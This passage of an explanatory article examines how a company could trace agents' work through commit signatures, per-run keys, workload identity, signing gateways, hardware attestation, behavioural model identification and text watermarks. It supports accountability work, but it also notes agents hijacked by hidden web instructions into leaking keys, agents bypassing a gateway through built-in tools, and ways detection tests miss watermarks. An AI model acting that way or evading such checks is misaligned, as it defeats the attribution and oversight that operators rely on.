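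If C worked like this, the faulty patch would have the developer as its author and committer, a valid signature from her key and a "Verified" label on GitHub. Git would have produced the same fields if she had written the patch by hand. The push record would also show her account. This evidence would correctly identify the key and the account, but the manager would wrongly conclude from it that the developer wrote the code. The manager would have less reason to be confident in that conclusion if the commit were unsigned.

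Some agents add a trailer that names them as co-author, but the trailer is just text in the commit message, and signing the commit doesn't prove that it's true. To tell C's commits from the developer's by their signatures, the company would have to give C a key that she doesn't use.

The agent's history may still help. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, keeps a different record from the cloud agent. GitHub says it saves each session on the developer's machine, including the prompts, the responses, the tools it used and details of the files it modified. By default, it also copies the session to her GitHub account, although in a company an administrator has to permit this first.

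| | Copilot cloud agent | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the record is | GitHub | The developer's machine, and her GitHub account if syncing is on |
| Who can read it by default | Anyone with access to the repository | Only the developer |
| Can she delete it? | No | Yes |

Permission to sync doesn't give administrators access to the sessions, so the manager would normally have to ask the developer to share hers. The streaming feature is an exception, since it covers Copilot CLI and several code editors as well as the cloud agent. Without streaming, the manager depends on a record that the developer, one of the people under investigation, can delete.

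Someone still has to match the record to the patch. If the commit has no link to a session, the engineer can compare the files the session changed with the files in the commit. That might work well if the agent committed the patch immediately, but less well if the developer edited the code for an hour first.

### Gitsign: short-lived certificates and a public log

Long-lived keys cause much of this trouble, because once a developer sets one up, any program on her computer may be able to use it. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, offers an alternative called *Gitsign*, which ties each signature to a recent login.

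Suppose the developer has installed it. When she commits a change, roughly this happens:

1. Gitsign opens a browser window, and she logs in with an account from a provider such as GitHub or Google.
2. Gitsign creates a temporary pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the public key to her login, usually through her email address.
3. Gitsign signs the commit and stores the certificate inside it.
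4. Gitsign records the signing details in Rekor, a public log.

The certificate soon expires, so a stolen key is useful only for a short time. But an ordinary validator would also reject the expired certificate if someone checked the commit a month later. Sigstore's *Gitsign FAQ* explains that the checker therefore uses the Rekor log to confirm that the certificate was valid when Gitsign used it. Sigstore's *Inspecting Gitsign Commit Signatures* adds that a full check requires both a matching signature and an entry for the commit in the log.

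The public log also lets the developer notice misuse. If an attacker gets into her email account and uses it to sign a commit, the signature leaves an entry that she can find. With an ordinary key, she might never see the forged commit. However, the log may also make public details of a private project's signatures, including her email address.

GitHub didn't recognise Gitsign signatures in 2025, though the Gitsign FAQ said it hopefully would soon. A commit could therefore pass Sigstore's check but appear as "Unverified" on GitHub, and an engineer who relied only on GitHub's label would have distrusted a valid signature.

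When C runs on the developer's machine, it can run the commit command, but gitsign requires the developer to log in through a browser window, so the certificate still contains her address. Having to log in might make her look at what she is signing. But gitsign has an optional cache that keeps the login available for a short time, during which C could sign further commits in her name.

It is more promising where no person is present. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, gives each job a short-lived token that proves the job's identity to other services. Chainguard, a software-security company, describes how gitsign detects this token and uses it instead of a browser login to obtain a certificate. This leaves no permanent key to store or lose, and the certificate contains information about who or what signed the commit. If C ran as its own job, the signature could identify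 that job without mentioning the developer. Agents inside one job would share its token, so A, B and C would each need a separate job.

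## Binding a signing key to one running agent

Suppose the company gives B a signing key of its own. B signs the finished sales report, the signature matches, and the certificate names the key's holder as "agent B, run 17". The manager would like to conclude that this run wrote the wrong figure, but she needs four premises to get there:

1. Nobody forged the signature or stole the key.
2. Only this instance could obtain a signature with the key.
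3. The instance made what it signed.
4. The name in the certificate refers to exactly one run.

The mathematics of signatures rules out forgery, but everything else depends on how the company runs its agents. Even if the manager is 95% sure of each of the four premises, and they are independent, she can be only about 81% sure of the conclusion.

### Objections to the four premises

A thief with B's key can sign anything in B's name. If the key is in a file on B's machine, other programs there may be able to read it, and B itself might send it to an attacker after reading hidden instructions on a web page. An attacker could also get the key through the software around the model. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, mentions backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, which users downloaded about 47,000 times in three hours. The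 best defense is to keep the key where the agent can't read it and to let it expire soon, so that it is harder to steal and a stolen key works only briefly.

Even if nobody steals B's key, others may be able to sign with it. As with A's chart, a program around the model does the signing, and anyone who controls that program can make it sign. The simplest case is when A, B and C share a key, which the company can fix by giving each run its own. An administrator who controls B's machine could still sign a report that B never saw. This is fairly unlikely to matter in the manager's inquiry, since the company already trusts its administrators with far more than a sales report. It matters much more in a dispute with a customer, because the company could have made the evidence itself.

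Cryptography helps least if B signed something it only passed on. B's signature on the report covers A's chart and every number that B copied from A's draft. The company can have its agents sign more often, so that a signed copy of A's draft would show whether the wrong figure was there before B's rewrite, much as a time-stamped copy would. To check that B didn't copy the wrong figure from a web page or a tool, the company also needs a record of what B read.

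A correct attribution may still leave out the cause. A hijacked agent keeps its valid credentials, a situation Otsuka and colleagues call "puppeteering". If B wrote the wrong figure because it followed instructions on a web page, B still generated the figure, and the manager can't tell from the signature that anyone else was involved.

Two runs may also sign under one name. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with an agent's container image (the package of software it runs from) or its API key can copy the agent indefinitely, and that the copies are cryptographically indistinguishable. If the company saves a snapshot of B that includes the key and starts it twice, both copies sign as run 17. The company can avoid this by creating the key when a run starts and never saving it with the session.

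But this ties the key to a process, while the working definition of an instance is a line of context. If A stops on Friday and resumes on Monday in a new process, one instance has two keys. If one process hosts both B and its fact-checking sub-agent, two instances may share a key. The company therefore needs a record of which keys each line of context used.

### A fresh key for each run

The simplest design might use a launcher program that B can't control. Before B starts, the launcher creates a key pair and a new run number. The company's certificate authority issues a certificate for the public key, valid for perhaps an hour. The launcher records which session history it loaded, and deletes the private key when B stops. If someone resumes the session, the launcher creates a new key and links it to the same history. If someone forks the session, the launcher also records the parent.

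As with Gitsign's short-lived keys, the company must time-stamp or log each signature and keep the log for as long as someone might ask about the work. Long tasks also need new certificates before they finish. The manager must trust the launcher, which could give B's key to another process, and the authority, which could certify any key under B's name.

### Workload identity

The authority must identify the program requesting a certificate. *Workload identity* systems already do this for ordinary cloud software. Otsuka and colleagues consider the open standard SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work to be the most mature option for authenticating agents.

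With SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, the company first registers a rule, which might give the name `spiffe://example.com/agents/b` to any process with a certain container image and user account. When B starts, it requests a credential from the SPIRE program on its machine. SPIRE checks B's properties with the operating system and the cloud platform instead of relying on B's own claim about its name, and issues a short-lived certificate or token only if those properties fit the rule. Another program on the same machine therefore can't get B's credential just by requesting it.

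According to Otsuka and colleagues, workload identity can distinguish thousands of simultaneous runs of one agent, but this depends on the rules that assign names. If A and B start from the same image under the same account, they match the same rule and get the same name. To tell them apart, the company would have to give each run a distinguishing property or keep track of individual certificates. SPIRE identifies processes, so it also wouldn't separate B from a sub-agent inside B's process.

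B may also need to prove its identity to servers beyond the first one it contacts. An encrypted connection identifies B to that server, but if the server calls another one on B's behalf, the second server can identify only the first. AIMS, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, addresses this with *proof tokens*. B uses its private key to sign details of each request, including its address, the time and a single-use number, so a thief can't reuse a copied token without the key. In April 2026, the draft's section on security considerations still read "TODO Security".

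The technology is practical enough that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE in production alongside related standards. The main drawback is the administrative work of operating the servers and maintaining a rule for every agent. The manager has to trust whoever can change those rules, as well as the operating system and cloud platform that report each program's properties.

### A signing service outside the agent's reach

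The company can also keep the key on a separate server and make B request each signature. GitHub probably does something like this for Copilot's commits. B sends the report to the server, which checks B's credential, signs the file with a key that B never sees, and records the file's hash, the run and the time. If the server also records B's inputs, the manager can check whether they already contained the wrong figure.

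aiAuthZ is a detailed example of such a server, although Kodathala designed it mainly to authorise actions. It is a gateway between an agent and its tools, on a machine for which the agent has no credentials:

1. The user's software tags each message with an HMAC, a code that both sides compute from the same secret key. The tag covers the user's ID, the session's ID, a hash of the message, a single-use number and the time.
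2. The gateway checks the tag and rejects a message if its number has appeared before or its time is outside a window of, by default, 300 seconds.
3. When the agent calls a tool, the agent software must include the ID of the latest verified message. The gateway then checks whether that user may take that action.
4. The gateway adds its decision to a log in which each row includes a hash of the row before, so that changing an old row breaks the chain.

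The gateway can also hold passwords and API keys and use them only after approving a call. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar "token vault", in which the agent has only a reference to a credential and the vault may make the call itself. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine then finds no long-lived secrets there.

For tracing, aiAuthZ's main limitation is that its keys belong to users. If one employee runs both agents A and B, their requests carry the same user's authority, and only the session IDs might separate them. The gateway also issues QR code receipts, whose tags cover the user's ID, the message's ID and a hash of its content. An average of 94% of these receipts still verified after image compression, resizing, screenshots and cropping, and the checker accepted none of 25 made with the wrong key. But a receipt traces an action only to the person who authorised it.

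An outsider could also object that the gateway holds the same secret keys as the users, so it could produce valid tags itself, as Kodathala acknowledges. Public-key signatures would fix this if each user kept their own private key, but they would need more key management and take longer to check. Someone who controls the whole database could also rewrite every row of the log and recompute the hashes, and nobody would notice unless the company had stored an earlier hash somewhere else.

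Speed is hardly a problem, since aiAuthZ's decisions took at most 0.03 milliseconds in tests on 15 models. It is harder to ensure that agents can't bypass the service. Kodathala connected two agent programs to the gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools on, and the model used those tools without going through the gateway. If B can save a report without using the signing service, the manager can infer very little from a missing signature. If the service is the only way to release a report, an unsigned report in B's name probably either isn't B's or was changed after its release.

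### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware can also sign a statement containing a hash of the program it has loaded, a process called *remote attestation*. If B's program creates its key inside the protected area and includes the public key in the statement, a customer can check that the key belongs to that program on genuine hardware. This is the best available evidence that an administrator didn't sign in B's name.

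But the hash identifies a program, so two runs of the same program have the same hash. Otsuka and colleagues write that attestation makes copying an agent harder, but that someone can replicate the environment on other machines. The company would still need a separate key for each run and a record of who started it.

The protected program may also be only part of the agent. If B uses a model on the provider's servers, the company can attest the software that sends requests and runs tools, but not the model that generates B's text. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that one piece of hardware may process requests from several instances in a single batch, so even attesting the provider's hardware wouldn't identify B. The provider's software would have to track which output belonged to which instance.

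Some researchers try to attest the model as well. SVIP, one of the methods that Otsuka and colleagues review, uses a model's internal state to show that a particular model produced an output. Another scheme puts a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. That would complicate tracing, because B would lose its identity if it changed models halfway through the rewrite, even though its context continued.

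Attestation requires suitable hardware, and the hash is of little use unless someone the customer trusts has inspected the program it identifies. The customer must also trust the chip maker. Otsuka and colleagues say researchers still need to measure, among other things, the overhead of such checks across a large fleet of agents.

### Delegation records for sub-agents

When B gives its fact-checking to a sub-agent, the company can give the sub-agent its own key and record which agent started it. OAuth is the usual system for letting a program act for a user, but its tokens can't link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it, as Chan and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper.

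The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has proposed "on-behalf-of" tokens that keep the user and the agent separate. A token for B might include:

```
"sub": "employee@example.com",
"act": { "sub": "agent-b-run-17" }
```

The first line names the employee, and the second names the agent acting for her. This works for one step, from the employee to B. For longer chains, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service trace a request back to the person who authorised it. They recommend research on schemes in which both sides sign each handover and no agent can pass on more permissions than it has.

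In the example, B could sign a record containing the sub-agent's public key and a hash of the task, and the sub-agent could sign its acceptance and its answer. If the wrong figure is in the signed answer, the manager knows that B received it from the sub-agent. But B may have given the sub-agent the wrong figure, so the manager would need to read the task too.

Each sub-agent adds a key and several log entries. If the agents belong to different companies, the companies also need logs they can match against each other, and few are close to having them. In the Gravitee survey, only 24.4% of organisations had full visibility of communication between their agents. The manager must also trust the platform to record every sub-agent. If B can start a sub-agent that the platform doesn't record, that sub-agent's work will look like B's.

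### Proposals for instance identifiers

Keys and tokens need to refer to a named instance of an agent. A 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues would give each instance a unique identifier, combined with information such as a description of the system, past incidents and links to related instances. The *deployer*, the organisation that runs the system for users, would issue the ID and send it with the agent's requests.

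An attacker can copy even a signed ID onto another agent's work. To prevent this "instance spoofing", the deployer would bind the ID to each output, much as a C2PA manifest binds its statements to a file. This works only if the deployer knows which instance produced the output, so the reader has to trust the deployer's records.

Those records can also miss that one instance continues another, because a user can paste an old conversation into a new session and the deployer may not notice. Deployers could look for similar inputs, but Chan and colleagues regard this as invasive and perhaps suitable only where the stakes are high. People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID, so Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites.

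The 2025 paper divides the work into three parts. *Identity binding* links an agent to a person or company, *certification* attests to the agent's properties, and an agent ID combines this information. The link to a person needn't be public, because an intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when someone has a legal claim. However, Chan and colleagues leave open how a reader can verify that a certificate belongs to a particular instance, which is what the manager needs to know.

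The record of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, is a reason to look closely at whoever issues the certificates. TRUSTe often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to make, and there is evidence that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

How widely an identifier has to work depends on who will use it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can refer to. A global identifier can point to a local one, so that the agent's home organisation can confirm that the agent exists. A local identifier such as "Run 17" is enough for the manager. A customer would need a global identifier and the company's confirmation, which she may not want to rely on if her dispute is with the company.

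The survey by Otsuka and colleagues suggests that the standards are still some way from meeting this need. Of the ten standards and guidance documents they rate, they consider only the workload-identity work around SPIFFE ready for production, and it covers identity but not permissions. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, lets an agent publish a signed "Agent Card" with its name and skills, but the operator writes the card and no third party checks it. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without tying it to hardware, and that even hardware doesn't yet solve the problem of copies.

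### Checking the model from its behaviour

The company's records may also be wrong about which model an agent used. A provider or reseller could advertise one model and serve another, and B's signature would still be valid. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, a method for identifying the model behind a coding agent from the way the agent works. The *harness* is the program that connects the model to files and tools.

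LIDAR gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

- The agent fixes a function that handles blank text incorrectly. One version leaves testing up to the agent, and the other requires a test.
- The agent runs some tests and fixes a bug. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error.
- The agent changes how a program handles usernames. In one version, a supplied test contradicts the instructions.

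Each version runs in a fresh session. LIDAR records what the agent does and in what order, including whether it tests its last edit or investigates an error before trying again. It converts the six runs into 272 numbers: 144 describe behaviour in particular runs, and 128 are measures of average behaviour and variation across all six.

It then compares this sample with reference samples from known models, using a separate set for each harness. The score for each model is:

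```
score = log( average of exp(-d² / 2t) )
```

Here, *d* is the distance between the new sample and one of the model's reference samples, and the average is over all of them. The distance gives less weight to features that vary a lot between runs of the same model, and accounts for features that tend to change together. LIDAR first moves each reference sample three-quarters of the way towards its model's average, which reduces the influence of unusual runs. The constant *t*, set to 4, controls how fast the score falls with distance. LIDAR picks the model with the highest score.

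Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families. They also ran a harder test with 16 known models and four unknown ones, in which LIDAR could answer "unknown".

| Harness | Correct model out of 24 | Best earlier method | Known model correctly identified, with "unknown" allowed | Unknown model mistaken for a known one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
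| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

Guessing would be right about 4% of the time in the first test, so the models clearly work differently. The result for mini-swe-agent is especially encouraging because Wang and colleagues had chosen LIDAR's settings using only the other two harnesses. The harder test is closer to a real audit, in which the substitute may be a model nobody has sampled. Its error rates are much higher, and also less certain because the test had only four unknown models.

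LIDAR remained fairly accurate when the researchers instructed models to hide their identity. On a smaller set of six models, accuracy stayed at 100% with OpenCode and fell from 97.2% to 91.7% with mini-swe-agent. They didn't test a model trained to imitate another, or an agent that changes models during a task.

LIDAR needs 90 runs to build the references for each model in each harness. The auditor also has to control the harness, so LIDAR isn't ready for a hosted service like Copilot's cloud agent. Because A, B and C use the same model, even a perfect version would return the same result for all three.

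LIDAR also cannot examine C's month-old patch, because the method requires the agent to perform test tasks. The company could run these tasks regularly from now on to check the model version in its records. A match would support the record for the day of the test, but the provider could have served a different model the day before.

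## Statistical watermarks that reveal a provider's model

Unlike LIDAR, a test for a statistical watermark doesn't need the agent, so someone with the right key could run it on the sales report a month after A and B finished it.

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", the model might give "overcast" and "grey" about the same probability, and the software would use a random number to choose between them.

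A watermark replaces that random number with one computed from a secret key and the last few tokens. The choice still looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can redo the computation later and check whether the text fits it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi could later recognise its digits from the list of moves.

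### The green list

The scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) is the easiest to test for. Before the model writes each token, the software does the following:

1. It hashes the previous token, together with a secret key if the provider wants to keep the test private.
2. It uses the hash to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green share is called γ (gamma) and is often a half.
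3. It adds a constant, δ (delta), to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. It converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token at random.

Adding δ to a raw score multiplies that token's weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 if δ is 2. If "overcast" is green, "grey" is red, and the model gives each a 50% chance, the watermark raises the chance of "overcast" to 88%. The effect is much smaller when one token is already very likely. If "Obama" has a 99% chance after "Barack" but happens to be red, its chance falls only to about 93%, even if every alternative is green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a "hard" version that bans red tokens, so the model couldn't write "Obama" there.

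Even the soft version changes what the model writes. "Obama" can lose six percentage points of probability when it is red but gain at most one when it is green, so unlikely words become slightly more common overall.

### Testing for green tokens

The checker needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. It recomputes the green list at each position and counts how many of the text's tokens are on their lists. *T* is the length of the text, and *G* is the number of green tokens.

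If the writer didn't have the key, each token had a chance γ of being green. *G* then behaves like the number of heads in *T* tosses of a weighted coin, with an average of γT and a variance of Tγ(1−γ). Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the test score:

```
z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))
```

For unmarked text of reasonable length, *z* roughly follows the standard bell curve. It exceeds 3.09 about once in 1,000 texts and exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000. The fit is approximate, partly because a green list of fixed size makes the tokens' colours slightly dependent on each other. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) shows that drawing each token's colour independently allows an exact test.

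Suppose γ is 0.5 and 60% of the tokens in B's rewrite are green. Then *G* is 0.6T, and the formula gives:

```
z = (0.6T − 0.5T) / (0.5√T) = 0.2√T
```

The expected score therefore reaches 3.09 at about 240 tokens, which is a long paragraph or two. About half of marked texts of that length would score lower, so the checker would need about 550 tokens to catch 95% of marked texts at the same false-alarm rate.

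A stronger watermark can be detected in less text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated news-like passages of about 200 tokens with a small open model, using a γ of 0.5 and a δ of 2. Almost 80% of the tokens were green, and the test detected 98.4% of the passages at a threshold of 4. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words, often because it was reproducing memorised text.

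The false-alarm rate hardly depends on who wrote the text, which is an unusual advantage. Ordinary AI-text detectors look for typical features of machine writing. In a 2023 experiment described by Schnell, seven of them wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. The green-list test shouldn't have this bias, because someone without the key can't favour green tokens, however plain their English is.

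Repeated phrases can make human writing look watermarked. If "sales" happens to be green after "quarterly", a human report that uses "quarterly sales" thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one random assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

### Aaronson's rule

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, worked out a watermark that doesn't change the model's probabilities while he was on leave at OpenAI. He outlined the idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022 and gave the full rule in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP.

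For each candidate token, the software computes a number *r* between 0 and 1 from the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate. It then calculates r^(1/p), where *p* is the probability the model gives the candidate, and picks the token with the largest result. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an *r* of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an *r* of 0.7. The results are 0.31 and 0.41, so the software picks "grey".

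The rule leaves the tokens' probabilities unchanged. The token with the largest r^(1/p) is also the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p. If *r* is random, that value behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate *p*. Among several such events, the chance that a particular one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here the rates are the tokens' probabilities, which add up to 1, so the rule picks each token with exactly its original probability *p*.

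To test a text, the checker recomputes *r* for each token and adds up the values of ln(1/(1−r)). A token in unmarked text contributes 1 on average. If the model had two equally likely options, a marked token contributes 1.5 on average, because the software picked the option with the higher *r*. If the model had only one option, a marked token contributes 1 on average, as in unmarked text.

Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to

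```
(1 / entropy²) × log(1 / error rate)
```

where the *entropy* is a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the options for each token. Halving the entropy quadruples the text needed. Greater confidence is comparatively cheap, since going from one error in 1,000 to one in a million only doubles the length. An OpenAI engineer built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

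The guarantee applies to someone who can't predict *r*. The same key and preceding words always give the same values of *r*, so the software will tend to make the same choice each time. Aaronson's rule also works by replacing the randomness in the model's choices, so it can't leave a mark if a developer sets the model's *temperature* to zero, which makes it always pick the likeliest token. The green list still can, because it changes the scores before the software picks.

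### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, picks each token in a knockout tournament. With three rounds, it works like this:

1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the key.
2. From the hash, it gives every token in the vocabulary three scores, each either 0 or 1. There is one score for each round.
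3. It draws eight candidates at random from the model's probabilities. The same token can appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates, and in each pair the token with the higher score for round one wins. A coin toss settles ties.
5. The four winners meet in round two and the last two in round three. The final winner becomes the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 tournament rounds. Actually running them all would require over a billion candidates per token, so practical software directly calculates each token's probability of winning.

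With two candidates in each match, the tournament doesn't change the model's probabilities on average. Suppose "overcast" has a 90% chance and "grey" 10%. In a single match, if only "overcast" scores 1, it wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance is 99%. If only "grey" scores 1, "overcast" wins only if both candidates are "overcast", so its chance is 81%. If both words score 1 or both score 0, its chance stays at 90%. These four cases are equally likely, so the average of 99, 81, 90 and 90 gives "overcast" its original 90% chance.

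With three candidates in each match, the same calculation gives 99.9, 72.9, 90 and 90, for an average of 88.2. That version produces a stronger watermark, but it makes "grey" more common than it would be under the model's own probabilities.

If the same four tokens come up twice in one response, the software will favour the same next word both times. SynthID-Text therefore skips the watermark when it has already used a context, a step known as *repeated-context masking*. This preserves the probabilities for a whole response, but several responses together still become a little less varied because they share a key.

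The test score is the average of the 0s and 1s for the tokens in the text. It should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

| Scheme | How it picks a token | Does it preserve the model's probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, soft version | At random, after boosting green tokens | No |
| Aaronson's rule | The largest r^(1/p) | Yes, on average over the random values |
| SynthID-Text, two per match | The tournament's winner | Yes, on average; masking extends this to a whole response |
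| SynthID-Text, more than two per match | The tournament's winner | No, but the mark is stronger |

Dathathri and colleagues at Google also compared watermarked and unwatermarked responses from Gemini, the company's chatbot, in ordinary use. Users' ratings of nearly 20 million responses showed no loss of quality.

### Why code carries so little signal

All three schemes depend on the model having a choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give this line as an example of text that leaves almost none:

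```
for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]
```

When text is predictable, a person and a model would write much the same thing after the first few characters. *WaterMod* (2025) measured lower entropy in models' code and mathematical solutions than in their ordinary prose.

Suppose four-fifths of the tokens in a script are forced, so they are green half the time with or without a watermark. If 60% of the remaining tokens are green, the overall share is 52%, and the green-list formula gives an expected score of only 0.04√T. That score reaches 3.09 at about 6,000 tokens instead of 240. C's patch changed only a few lines. If that came to 60 tokens, its expected score would be about 0.3, and more than a third of unmarked snippets would score higher by chance.

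The wrong figure in the sales report is even harder to trace. If B copied "4.1 million" from A's draft, B had no real choice of token, and even if B made the number up, it is only a few tokens long. The manager could at best test the surrounding paragraph and infer that whoever wrote it also wrote the number, which may not be true.

Researchers usually test code watermarks on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. They report AUROC, the chance that a random watermarked program scores higher than a random unmarked one, where guessing gives 50%.

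*Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking* (2025) trains a method called CodeTracer to choose where in a program to place its watermark. *RMCW* (2026) uses an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to compare its own method with older ones, including EXP, the name researchers use for Aaronson's scheme. *Signature filtering* (2026) credits that scheme to Aaronson and the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner. *PromptMark* (2026) uses prompts to steer the model's choice of names for variables and functions, without changing the sampling.

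| Source | Tasks | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking* | HumanEval | Detectors that use no watermark | 47.6–52.0% |
| *Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking* | HumanEval | CodeTracer | 77.7% |
| *RMCW* | MBPP | Green list | 85.8% |
| *RMCW* | MBPP | RMCW | 87.2% |
| *RMCW* | MBPP | Aaronson's scheme | 90.7% |
| *PromptMark* | MBPP | Prompted names, best result | 99.4% |

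The studies used different models and settings, so small differences between their results mean little. But detectors that used a watermark clearly did better than those that didn't, which were no better than guessing.

These figures are less useful for tracing than they look. A method with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a strict threshold. One method in PromptMark's tests caught only 39% of marked programs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The tasks also call for complete new functions, whereas C edited existing code and probably had to keep the existing names. PromptMark would have few places to put a mark in such a patch, and its results were slightly worse on HumanEval, where the solutions contain fewer names and comments. Its strictest version also produced names that looked forced, so a programmer might notice or change them.

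Watermarks can also damage the code. In *RMCW*, every watermark lowered the share of programs that passed their tests. This is surprising for Aaronson's scheme, which should preserve the model's probabilities when averaged over keys. One possible explanation is that a test with a single key doesn't reflect that average, particularly for code, which is repetitive. CodeTracer's best pass rate on HumanEval was 62.7%, compared with 58.1% to 61.7% for earlier watermarks.

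### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text to comply with EU law. Anthropic describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), the watermark is on by default and users can't turn it off.

Coverage has grown quickly, and by 3 December 2026 Anthropic's support page listed text watermarks for 19 models, including several from before August. The watermark applies wherever people use these models, including in Claude Code and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. So if A, B and C ran on Claude, most of what they wrote would have come from a watermarked model. Six of the older models may not watermark text reliably if a developer has changed the temperature or similar settings.

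If A runs the company's script to print a table of sales, the table has no watermark because the script chooses the characters. If C writes a patch, the watermark will be sparse. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't apply where code needs an exact term, although it can appear in comments and other places where the wording is arbitrary. C's commit message explaining the patch might therefore contain more signal than the patch, if the message is longer than a line.

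How much of B's watermark a text contains also depends on how heavily B edited it. If B only corrected the grammar in A's draft, B would have chosen only a handful of words. A French translation by B would contain a full watermark because B would have chosen every word, even though the facts and the argument were A's. Anthropic says that the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

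For now, the manager probably couldn't run the test herself. In early December, the detector was in private preview, open to regulators, law enforcement, the media, researchers and certain other groups. Some companies that must check marks on their own Claude output to comply with EU law can also get access. Her company might qualify, but not solely because of an internal inquiry into a wrong figure.

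Even with access, she couldn't use it to choose between A and B, because Anthropic says that nothing in the watermark or its key identifies a person, an organisation or a chat. A positive result for the second half of the report would mean that Claude was probably involved in writing it, which she already knew. The result would be more useful if she suspected that an employee had written the passage by hand. A long passage with no sign of a watermark would support that suspicion, if the model was on Anthropic's list and nobody had rewritten the text since. But a positive result wouldn't rule out the employee, who might have used Claude.

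### Looking for Claude's mark without the key

Outsiders can't verify most of this. Anthropic's two accounts give no detection rates, and only Anthropic can say whether its detector works as described. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a similar problem with Aaronson. If the police ask a provider whether its model wrote a letter, the provider could deny it without running the test. Aaronson replied that a more ambitious scheme would let anyone check for the mark but allow only the provider to apply it, and that he didn't know how to build one.

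Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find Claude's watermark without the key. A keyed watermark makes certain words more likely after certain contexts. So if a model has to write a string of digits and then pick one of four fruits, the digits should push the choice in the same direction whatever sentence they appear in.

An existing version of this test found no watermark in ten setups with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Desyatirikov then showed with an open model how the test could miss a working watermark. The test asks the model to repeat digits from the prompt. If the watermarking software includes the prompt when checking for repeated text, repeated-context masking turns the watermark off where the test tries to detect it.

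In the redesigned test, Desyatirikov shows the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asks for it without the spaces, so the model has to write a new string. Only the last digit varies. With Fable 5.1, the share of responses naming the preferred fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on that digit. With Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which Anthropic hadn't yet listed as watermarked, the share varied by 7 and 12 points.

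This wasn't conclusive. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused more often for some digits than for others, which broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model with no watermark also varied by 59 points on the same kind of prompt, so a large effect can occur without a watermark.

The better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added both comparison models to its list. On identical prompts, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 to 47 points, with no refusals. The digits now shifted its choices in much the same directions as they shifted Fable's (a correlation of 0.86). Two newer models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, showed the same pattern. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear pattern, which Desyatirikov couldn't explain.

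These models would be expected to share a pattern if they use the same keys, which Desyatirikov considers the most plausible explanation. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the settings. If this explanation is right, a positive result may not even identify the model version. It would trace a text to the provider, the broadest possible level, and to the models that share the keys.

### Google, OpenAI and open models

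Google began watermarking text earlier than Anthropic. Dathathri and colleagues reported in October 2024 that Gemini was already using SynthID-Text. Google has also limited access to its detector. Aaronson described Google's scheme as extremely similar to his own in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he published in late 2025, but complained that Google was "stingy" about letting people use the detection tool.

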